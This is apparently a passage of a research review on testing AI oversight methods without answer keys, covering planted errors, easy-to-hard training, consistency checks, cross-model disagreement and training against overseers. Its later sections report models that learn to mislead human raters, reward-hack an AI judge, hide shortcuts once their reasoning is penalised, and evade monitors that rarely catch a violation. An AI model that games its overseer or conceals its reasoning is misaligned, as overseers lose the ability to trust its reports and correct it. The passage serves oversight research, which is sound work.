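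Planted errors can look realistic one by one and still be less varied than real errors. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 AI-made mistakes for the work of real students. Yet two kinds of mistake, faulty conditions and faulty boundaries, made up 68% of the AI's total. The real students' mistakes were much more varied, and 28% of them didn't fit any of the main categories. An overseer could do well on the AI's mistakes by learning to look for just those two kinds.

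A deeper limit is that testers can only plant errors they recognize as errors. A tester in 1880 could have planted a sign error in a paper about the aether, but not the mistaken belief that the aether existed, because the tester would have shared that belief. Planted errors, like marking by experts, are therefore weak evidence of whether an oversight method catches mistakes that a whole field makes.

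Comparing planted errors with natural ones, as Mahmud did, would make planted-error results more trustworthy. The comparison is most useful when the natural errors were found through an experiment or a program's failure, because a set of errors found by reviewers will leave out the kinds they tend to miss. If a method did about equally well on planted and natural errors in several fields, researchers would have better reason to rely on planted errors in a field where natural ones are hard to collect.

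The answer key needs checking too. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of correct and buggy designs, but in six pairs the "buggy" version was equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of a quirk in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 times reviewers seemed to miss a bug. When overseers rarely make mistakes, even a few wrong labels can account for much of the apparent failure rate.

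### Training on easy tasks

Reliable labels are easier to get for easy tasks than for hard ones. Researchers have therefore tried training models on easy tasks with reliable labels, in the hope that the models will also do well on hard tasks that lack them, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, got encouraging results. They measured what they called the supervision gap recovered,

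SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on none. If the untrained model scores 50%, easy training raises this to 58% and hard training to 60%, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. The formula resembles the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments, but the starting point is the same model without training.

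Using Llama 2 and other open models, Hase and colleagues usually found an SGR between 70% and 100% on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Training on easy questions could even work better than training on hard ones if the hard questions were labeled less reliably, for example if 20% of their labels were wrong compared with 10% for the easy questions. But performance could fall when the test questions were much harder than the training questions. In one test on college questions, the SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after third-grade ones.

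The ability to judge answers may carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to produce them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) noted that models trained to solve easy problems often fail on hard ones, and proposed instead training a verifier on easy problems and using it to judge another model's attempts at hard ones. An oversight method has to do something similar, since a person could check the verifier's work on easy problems before relying on it for hard ones.

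Later work was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the results of thousands of AI models instead of asking people. Their formula, borrowed from educational testing, gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If the difficulty is two points higher than the ability, the chance is about 12%.

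One study divided each of six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes the model did worse than it had without training.

Human measures of difficulty were often a poor guide to what was hard for models. The number of steps in a solution was moderately correlated with difficulty for models on grade-school mathematics problems (0.49) but not on a set of competition problems (−0.08). Some apparent successes at generalizing from easy questions to hard ones may therefore have involved questions that were not much harder for the model. This can't fully explain those successes, because Hase and colleagues found that their models got more questions wrong as the human measures of difficulty rose.

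Testers can avoid some of this confusion by using problems whose size they control. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained models on graphs (networks of points and lines) with no more than 14 points and lines in total. Every training method they tried, except plain fine-tuning on examples, also improved results on larger graphs. Unlike one average score, results at many sizes can show whether accuracy falls slowly or collapses at some point. They still can't show what happens beyond the largest size tested, and a larger graph is a simpler kind of difficulty than a new scientific idea. Hase and colleagues say their own results may not apply to unsolved scientific questions.

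### Datasets that flatter the method

Even a test with the right level of difficulty can be too easy in other ways. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of the usual tests of easy-to-hard training and of unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model knows without using labels. In the usual datasets, truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false claims are equally common, and every question has an answer. Real tasks may lack all three features, so the researchers built datasets that lacked each one.

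They tested several methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

- Bootstrapped prompting shows the model examples labelled with its own earlier guesses, then repeats the process with the new guesses.
- Contrast-consistent search looks at the model's internal activity when it reads a claim followed by "yes" and the same claim followed by "no". It searches for a pattern that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores, as a measure of truth should.
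- Principal component analysis uses the same pairs and picks out the pattern that varies most between them.
- An easy-to-hard probe learns to recognise truth from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

They also tried combining easy labels with contrast-consistent search and pooling the predictions of many probes. For comparison, they trained some versions on the correct labels to see how well the model could do with full supervision.

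Canavan and colleagues gave the model a right and a wrong solution to each grade-school mathematics problem in a set. To make something other than truth stand out, they added a sentence in which a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and question marks mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense mostly lowered it by less than two. The professor's opinion seems to have stood out to the model much more than the punctuation did, and the methods picked up whatever stood out.

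Two other datasets gave similar results. When the researchers asked whether statements by politicians and other public statements were factually correct, every method except a group that pooled several principal components sorted them more by political leaning than by correctness. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. A model trained on human labels may similarly learn to predict what people believe, but these methods made their mistakes without any human labels.

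The test of unbalanced data used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set. The score was the chance that a method would rank a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The proportions couldn't affect this probe because it never used the unbalanced examples.

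Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did significantly worse than with balanced data when every mathematics solution in the training set was right, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues had expected both cases to cause trouble. Since they were wrong about one of them, a company using such a method on unlabelled data would probably struggle to predict how it would behave.

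For questions without an answer, they mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the variation in all the scores that came from within the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

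where G is the set of mathematics scores and X is an equal mixture of both sets. The result is 50% if the method treats both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if its scores spread out only for mathematics. Some methods were good at telling right from wrong mathematics, with ranking scores above 0.8, but none of the methods without labels for this task reached 60% relative confidence. At 60%, if both sets have the same average, the scores for the opinions vary about two thirds as much as the scores for the mathematics.

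A probe trained on correct labels separated the two kinds of question well, so the model contained the necessary information and the other methods failed to find it. Combining methods or pooling many probes sometimes helped, but no technique did reliably well across the tests.

These tests show that a good score on an ordinary dataset can depend on properties that the real task may not have. Canavan and colleagues warn of "silent" failures, because without an answer key a company might not notice that a method had stopped tracking the truth until something went badly wrong. But the results don't show that every such method will fail. The models were old and fairly small and had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the researchers tested no weak-to-strong training and no methods that retrain the whole model. The mixture of mathematics and politics was also artificial, and some methods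 only learned to tell the two sources apart.

### Knowing when not to answer

On a task where nobody knows the answer, the best response is sometimes to say that the evidence doesn't settle it. Many tests give overseers no reason to say so. Mahmud let reviewers abstain but counted every abstention as wrong when calculating accuracy. That is sensible when every design has a right verdict, but it can't show whether a model abstains at the right times. One model, Gemma 4 31B, reported complete confidence on 224 of 228 designs and was right on only 79% of them.

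A scoring rule can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs four and an abstention scores zero. If p is the overseer's chance of being right, answering is better than abstaining only when

p − 4(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 80%. The test should mix questions that have answers with questions that don't, because otherwise an overseer could do well by always answering or by never answering.

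In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) examined their company's system for answering questions about databases. The system could show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. On one set of questions, the original version withheld 36% of the correct answers. They then wrote a simpler rule based on asking the AI each question five times. If at least four results agreed and no other check found a problem, the system would show the answer without a warning. They settled on this rule before collecting any answers to a second set of questions.

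On the second set, the new rule cut the share of correct answers withheld from 49% to 9%. Of the answers shown without a warning, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 7.4% of all answers, so the error rate was still more than half of what it would have been with no filtering.

Agreement between repeated attempts can't reveal a mistake that the AI makes every time. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a company that wants to know how many of its sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable search of the location column finds 2, but the real number is 213, because the company stopped filling in that column years ago. Five attempts could all return 2. The AI should withhold the answer, but nothing in the database shows that the column is out of date.

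Testers can also make such questions by taking a problem with a known answer and removing a fact that the answer depends on, so that the right response is to abstain. This avoids the weakness in the mixture of mathematics and politics, because the two versions have the same subject and style and differ only in the missing fact. The same method could work for an AI-written safety analysis. A tester could remove the one experiment that supports the conclusion and see whether reviewers still approve the analysis.

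## What can be tested when nobody has the answer yet?

When a tester plants an error or hides a story, the answer exists before the test begins. Other questions have no answer yet but will get one, such as when an experiment finishes. An overseer can judge an AI's work on such a question today, and the tester can score the verdict once the answer is known. Someone could have recorded physicists' verdicts on the aether in 1880, for example, and scored them in 1905. In these tests, unlike those with planted errors, the tester doesn't know the answer in advance either.

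### Questions that are already settled

Few testers can wait 25 years for an answer, but they can backtest a method on a past question. They give the AI and the overseer only the information available before a certain date, then compare the overseer's verdict with what happened. For example, to test a method for judging forecasts about a political crisis, they could use a similar crisis from some years ago and withhold all news after its first week.

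An AI model's training text contains little or nothing from after a date called its knowledge cutoff. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several tests that use research finished after the cutoff. In one, non-experts try to solve a problem from that research with help from AI agents. Researchers vary how the team is organised and how it reviews the agents' work, then measure how often each arrangement reaches the correct result. In another, an agent receives the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a completed project, and researchers compare how well the agent and people continue the work.

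Older models can be tested on more finished research because their training text ends earlier. If it ends three years ago, there are three years of results to use. But older models are also weaker, and a company wants to know about the model it finished last month, for which there are hardly any results.

A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests testing a model on a computer security problem that has since been solved. DiffPure is a defence against images altered to fool an AI, and a later attack called DiffAttack got past it. A tester could take a model whose training ended just after DiffPure came out, ask it how to defeat the defence, and compare its proposal with the methods that worked. The commenter would also put the question to people who answered before the attack was known, or to people from another subfield who hadn't heard of it.

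That condition is hard to meet in tests of oversight, because human overseers have no knowledge cutoff. Anyone who knows the subject well enough to judge a question has probably heard the answer. Testers can recruit people from neighbouring fields, who know less than the real reviewers would, or use results so recent that few people have seen them.

The answers may also have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers may add newer text late in training, and findings often circulate in talks and drafts long before publication. Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of questions whose answers were in its training data and 60% of the rest. If the training data included answers to a fifth of the test questions, the judge will score 67%, and the tester may credit the oversight method with the extra seven points.

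One check comes from a commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* who had built a similar benchmark. The tester gives the model a paper's title and authors and asks it to recall as many details as it can. The tester then asks the same of a model that certainly predates the paper, to see how much a model can guess. This baseline is needed because a title can reveal a paper's main result, as *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* does.

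In a test of oversight, it also matters which model remembers the answer. If the judge remembers it, the tester learns nothing about the debate from the verdict. If only the debaters remember it, the test still has some value, but their advantage comes from remembering a fact, as in the hidden-story experiments, rather than from reasoning better.

Hindsight can spoil the choice of cases even when no answers have leaked. A tester today might ask whether the aether existed, but many nineteenth-century physicists assumed it did and asked how the Earth moved through it. An overseer could have carefully weighed both sides of their question without noticing the mistaken assumption. By asking whether the aether existed, the tester has already done the hardest part of the overseer's job, which is finding the assumption to question.

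Backtests also favour questions that somebody settled fairly soon. Testers can correct this by choosing cases with a rule that ignores the outcome, such as taking every experiment that a laboratory registered in a given month, including those that failed or gave unclear results. Recording verdicts before the results exist is better still, if the tester can wait.

Even when an answer arrives later, it may not settle the question people care about. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The predictions can be checked as soon as someone runs the tests. But if the tests measure honesty poorly, an AI could predict every result and still be poor at identifying honest models.

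### Proofs that a computer checks later

Mathematics is a good field for recording an overseer's verdict before anyone knows the answer. AI models can write proofs in ordinary prose, and Bowkis and colleagues cite some that were convincing but false. Once someone has translated such a proof into code, a proof checker can determine whether it is valid. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Suppose a company releases 700 mathematics papers written by an AI, 300 with such code and 400 without.

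A tester could use them as follows:

1. An overseer, perhaps a graduate student with an AI critic, reads the written proof and records a verdict, a level of confidence and the step that looks weakest.
2. The tester stores this record where nobody can change it.
3. Someone, most likely another AI, translates the proof into code.
4. When the checker rules on the code, the tester scores the verdict.

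Nobody needs to know the answer at the first step, and the score at the last step doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. The same design would work for comparing oversight methods if some overseers read the proof alone, some read it with a critic, and some read it after a debate.

Testers could start with the papers that already have code, with the code removed. But if the checker accepts all of that code, testers can use these papers to measure only how often an overseer rejects good work. Measuring how often the overseer catches bad work requires wrong proofs, and there may not be many. If 1% of the 400 proofs without code are wrong, there are only four. An overseer who caught three of them would have a measured catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The model's discarded drafts would probably be more useful than the papers the company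 chose to release.

If the checker accepts the code, the theorem is true as the code states it, but someone still has to confirm that this is the theorem in the paper. The written proof may still be faulty, because the translator may have repaired a bad step. A tester who didn't know about the repair would mark down an overseer who had rightly objected to that step. A failed translation is weaker evidence, since the translator may just have run out of time or lacked definitions that the code depends on. If difficult proofs take longest to translate, the first scores will come mostly from the easy ones.

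None of this extends to hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a model built to have a particular flaw. Someone must decide how relevant that experiment is to whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The answer can't be derived from axioms. A checker could confirm that a risk estimate follows if ten experiments are independent, but someone has to judge whether they are.

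Some judgements in mathematics have no clear answer when people make them but get one later. An overseer could read two AI-written plans for solving a problem and predict which is more likely to lead to a proof. A checked proof would eventually show, at least partly, whether the prediction was right, although a good plan can fail because nobody worked on it hard enough.

### Judging research proposals

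For many questions in AI safety, no decisive experiment or proof is on the way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) argues that human judgement then has to serve as the ground truth, and that testers should look for cases where people agree. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. For each pair, a model has to identify which proposal an experienced researcher preferred.

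Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgements in which researchers had strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept those judgements, but only for pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. Other researchers'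 scores agreed with 77% of the remaining labels.

Each label is therefore one confident person's opinion, one that others would usually share. The 77% measures agreement, and the labels don't depend on how any of the proposed studies would turn out. The marketing practitioners who predicted A/B tests also agreed with each other, but were right about half the time.

A model that did well on TASTE could reasonably take over some of the feedback these researchers give, such as a first sorting of ideas. But its score wouldn't show that it could pick the research most likely to make AI safe. Selecting for agreement also removes the contested proposals, which are the ones a company would most want help with. Judging from the recorded discussions, about 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and experiments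 could settle many of those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can settle. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal.

Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. All the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would have a 95% chance of scoring between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is borderline.

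These scores may be too low. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 had written little reasoning and had no web search. The commenter doubted that either the researchers or the model had enough to form a considered opinion. The models also tended to favour whichever proposal better answered the question it was written for, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

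Showing the models examples of the researchers' ratings helped some of them, but the models' explanations showed that they often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. A model that learns this way gets better at predicting the ratings without getting better at judging research.

Another benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is a backtest that uses later publications as its answer key. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four research communities, frozen at 2025, and were scored on how closely the proposals matched what those communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the literature they cited and in their ideas. Publications are a less hurried measure than ten-minute ratings, but they too reflect opinion, along with funding and fashion.

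*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results to evaluate models. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem in AI research, and a separate coding agent runs them. Efficiency is measured by how much computing the model needs to reach a given score. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

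The best models now outdo experts at designing experiments towards a measurable goal, while models do little better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers prefer. These findings are compatible because Sherburn gives the model a problem, whereas much of a TASTE judgement concerns whether a problem is worth working on. Tasks with measured results look more useful for testing oversight. A tester could show an overseer two AI-designed experiments, ask which will get closer to the goal, and then run both. This would provide correct answers for one part of research judgement, but not for the choice of problem.

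### Contradictions

The TASTE experiment also exposed a fault that can be detected without labels. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points. The order doesn't affect which proposal is better, so at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a general method on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. People can tell when a superhuman chess engine gives opposite judgements of two equivalent positions, even if they can't tell which judgement is correct, and the researchers found such cases. They also found an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. People can see that this is a mistake without knowing the right bail decision.

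Checking an AI's answers for contradictions gives a minimum error rate. Suppose an AI answers 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a claim is true and then whether it is false. If it says "yes" to both questions in 12 pairs, at least 12 of its 200 answers (6%) are wrong. The check doesn't give a maximum error rate, because an AI that never contradicted itself could still be wrong on all 200.

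A tester can also check whether the overseer approves contradictory conclusions. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same experimental data. One argues to a panel of reviewers that the next model is safe to release, and the other argues to a separate panel that it isn't. If both panels use the same review process and approve the analyses they see, the tester knows that the process has approved at least one wrong conclusion, but not which one. This could be a strong test of how a company reviews safety analyses, because it uses the real question instead of a stand-in task. Even if the panels never approve contradictory conclusions, they may share an assumption that leads them all to the same wrong one.

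### Disagreement between models

A model that is confidently wrong may give the same answer however often someone asks. A different model might not. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the example of asking when the United States entered the Second World War. One model confidently answered 1942. A second model, reading that answer, gave it a low probability, which was a warning that it might be wrong. (The year was 1941.)

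They measured the second model's surprise with a standard formula,

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer and pₜ is the probability the second model gives to each token in turn. For a one-token answer this is simply 1/p. An answer that the second model considers 50% likely scores 2, and one it considers 1% likely scores 100. The second model only has to read the answer, which is much cheaper than solving the problem itself.

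Gorbett and Jana tested the measure by calculating the chance that a random wrong answer would score higher than a random right one. Guessing would give 0.5. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test from the first sandwiching experiment, the measure averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on grade-school mathematics, at 0.62 against 0.58. On general-knowledge questions with no supporting text, the model's own uncertainty was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75. When the second model solved the mathematics problems itself and the researchers compared the two models' answers, the figure rose to about 0.90.

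The worst result was the surprise measure's score of 0.42, worse than guessing, with Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B on general-knowledge questions with a supporting text. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to the second model having the same gaps as the first. On MMLU, by contrast, some of the best results came from models of the same size from different developers, which suggests that different training can matter more there than greater ability.

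All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. This is the reverse of scalable oversight, where the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. The measure can be computed without an answer key, but testing how far it can be trusted required one.

Shared mistakes can also make agreement misleading. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 10 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about one question. But if they share training data, they might give the same wrong answer to six.

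| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models disagree | 18 | 8 |
| Questions on which they agree | 82 | 92 |
| Wrong answers among those they agree on | 1 (1.2%) | 6 (6.5%) |

A company without an answer key can measure only how often the models disagree. The second pair looks better because its models disagree less, but the answers they agree on are wrong about five times as often as the first pair's. Low disagreement is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the models make different mistakes.

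### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but a specialist may still be able to rule out some answers. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient, for example, may be sure that the illness isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such exclusions alone.

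Each question has K options, exactly one of which is right, and one specialist per option. The tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether that person's option is the answer. If the specialist says no, the tester records whether the AI had chosen that option. Let q be the share of "no" answers that rule out the AI's choice.

The AI's accuracy follows from q in two steps. If the AI is right, it can't have chosen the excluded option, because that option is wrong. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and since the specialist excluded one of these at random, the chance of a match is 1/(K − 1). The AI is wrong in a share 1 − accuracy of cases, so

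q = (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1),

and therefore

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q.

If an AI chooses the excluded option on 10% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%, even though nobody has supplied any right answers.

Exclusions contain less information than full answers, so the tester needs more of them. To get an equally precise estimate, the number of exclusions for each full answer is

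1 + (K − 2) / accuracy.

If an AI is 70% accurate on questions with four options, about 3.9 exclusions, each ruling out one wrong option, are needed to estimate its accuracy as precisely as one full answer would. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, 71 are needed. Yin and colleagues got an imprecise estimate from exclusions on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where an AI had to identify a company's industry from 16 possibilities. Full answers put its accuracy at 19%, while exclusions put it at 11%, with a typical error of about 16 points. The estimates were much closer on medical abstracts, at 70% from full answers and 69% from exclusions.

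No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from datasets with known answers, so every exclusion was correct. Real experts can make mistakes, and the formula is sensitive to them. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 70%, there are four options, and 5% of exclusions wrongly rule out the right answer. The AI will often have chosen the right answer, so q rises from 10% to 13% and the estimated accuracy falls to 61%.

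Mistakes that the specialists share with the AI raise the estimate instead. Suppose when the AI has chosen a wrong option, the specialist for that option wrongly confirms it half the time. Those cases no longer count as exclusions, and the estimate rises to about 84%. Choosing the specialist at random matters for a similar reason. If people volunteered only the exclusions they found obvious, a capable AI would look nearly perfect because it would rarely have chosen those options.

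The method could still be useful in large organisations, where knowledge is divided up. Yin and colleagues suggest using it when a software service fails and no engineer understands the whole system, because each can say whether the fault lies in their own part. An AI company could do the same when a model misbehaves, by asking different teams whether the cause was the training data, the reward, the instructions or the monitoring. But the real cause has to be one of the options. If it isn't, every team will correctly say no, and an AI that picks one of the four causes will match the excluded option a quarter of the time. The formula will then give the AI an accuracy of 25%, even though it is always wrong.

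## Does a good test result survive training against the overseer?

In most of the tests described so far, the overseer's verdicts had no effect on the answers. But training the AI on those verdicts makes the kinds of answer the overseer approves more common and the kinds it rejects rarer, so the overseer's mistakes affect which answers it has to judge later.

Suppose an AI gets 40% of a set of questions right. Its overseer approves 90% of the right answers and only 2% of the wrong ones, so about 95% of its verdicts are correct. But the 2% isn't random. It consists of one persuasive kind of wrong answer, which this overseer always approves. Now suppose that each round of training reproduces every kind of answer in proportion to how often the overseer approved it. If s is the share of one kind of answer and a is its approval rate, its share after the next round is

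new share = (s × a) / (total of s × a for all kinds of answer).

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 37% |
| 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 80% | 92% |
| 30 | 59% | 94% |
| 50 | 15% | 99% |

The first round helps a lot, because it removes all the wrong answers that the overseer recognises and leaves only the persuasive ones. The ratio of persuasive wrong answers to right answers grows by about 11% every round, since the overseer approves all the persuasive wrong answers but only 90% of the right ones. By round 50, persuasive wrong answers make up 85% of the output. A company without an answer key would see only the last column, which improves every round.

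Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why an overseer's average error rate can mislead. Training would eliminate the persuasive answers if the overseer approved them less often than right ones, so the danger comes from wrong answers that it approves more often. When the AI can't answer a question correctly, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce, so training will favour any wrong answer the overseer sometimes approves.

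A fixed test can easily miss such answers. If they make up one answer in 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including one. Training can also lead to answers that the original model would almost never have written, so a sample from that model would be very unlikely to contain them.

### Approval without correctness

This has happened with human overseers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct.

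Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed the process step by step with an AI judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It judged each solution eight separate times, and the reward was the fraction of times it approved. The researchers used an answer key only to monitor the training.

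The judge's approval kept rising. The model's accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell. To see how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. In the example above, the overseer's MCC would fall from 0.89 to slightly below zero after a single round, although 97% of the answers would then be right. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily.

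When the researchers also cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model became much worse at applying its mathematical skill to new problems, but its ability to win the judge's approval declined less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while the skills needed to solve one problem may not help with the next. If so, a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect how the model behaves on all the others.

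A penalty can go wrong in the same way as a reward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

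If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, though two runs are limited evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

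Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this follows from the incentives. Suppose an AI agent earns a reward for completing a task and pays a penalty when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays whenever

extra reward > chance of detection × penalty.

If breaking the rule adds 0.4 to the expected reward and the penalty for being caught is 2, the agent gains by breaking it when the chance of detection is below 20%. A monitor that catches half of all violations will discourage most of them. But if it catches one kind only 10% of the time, that kind still gives the agent 0.2 more expected reward than obeying the rule, and training will favour it. A better monitor makes such violations harder for the agent to find, but Baum expects further training to make the agent better at evading the monitor too.

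### Training models by debate

The debate experiments with withheld texts and answers used fixed models, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed debate as a way of training models. An early attempt to do this in 2023 produced no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using a version of the QuALITY reading test with two possible answers. Their debaters had to argue for whichever answer they were given. The 2026 experiments let the model choose its own answer, so researchers could also see whether the answers improved.

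Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment. The same model learned both to write solutions and to argue against them. If the judge's verdicts gave the solution a reward of r, the critic got 1 − r, so the critic gained from pointing out the flaws that the judge would otherwise have missed.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
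| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened as training continued. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. With the judge alone, someone would have had to stop training at the right moment, which is impossible to identify without an answer key.

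Some of this stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of the training examples taught the model to write solutions. A critic and slower training would both delay the point at which the model starts to exploit the judge. But when the researchers compared early and late versions of the two players, neither was clearly improving after about 40% of the run, which suggests that the debate run wasn't still at an early stage of learning when it ended.

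The critic also needed a limit on the length of its critiques. Without one, it soon won almost every exchange. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all of them worked. They think that unless something restricts the players, debate training will probably lead them to exploit the judge. A limit of 150 words may do little harm when the flaw is a wrong step in a calculation, but it could seriously handicap a critic trying to explain why ten experiments share a doubtful assumption.

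Results with fixed models were a poor guide to the value of longer debates. In those experiments, almost all the benefit came from the first critique. In the training experiment, adding a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critic, also made no difference with the normal judge. But when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the third turn helped a lot, bringing the model's accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. So a test on fixed answers can make part of a method look useless when it actually helps by slowing exploitation of the judge during training.

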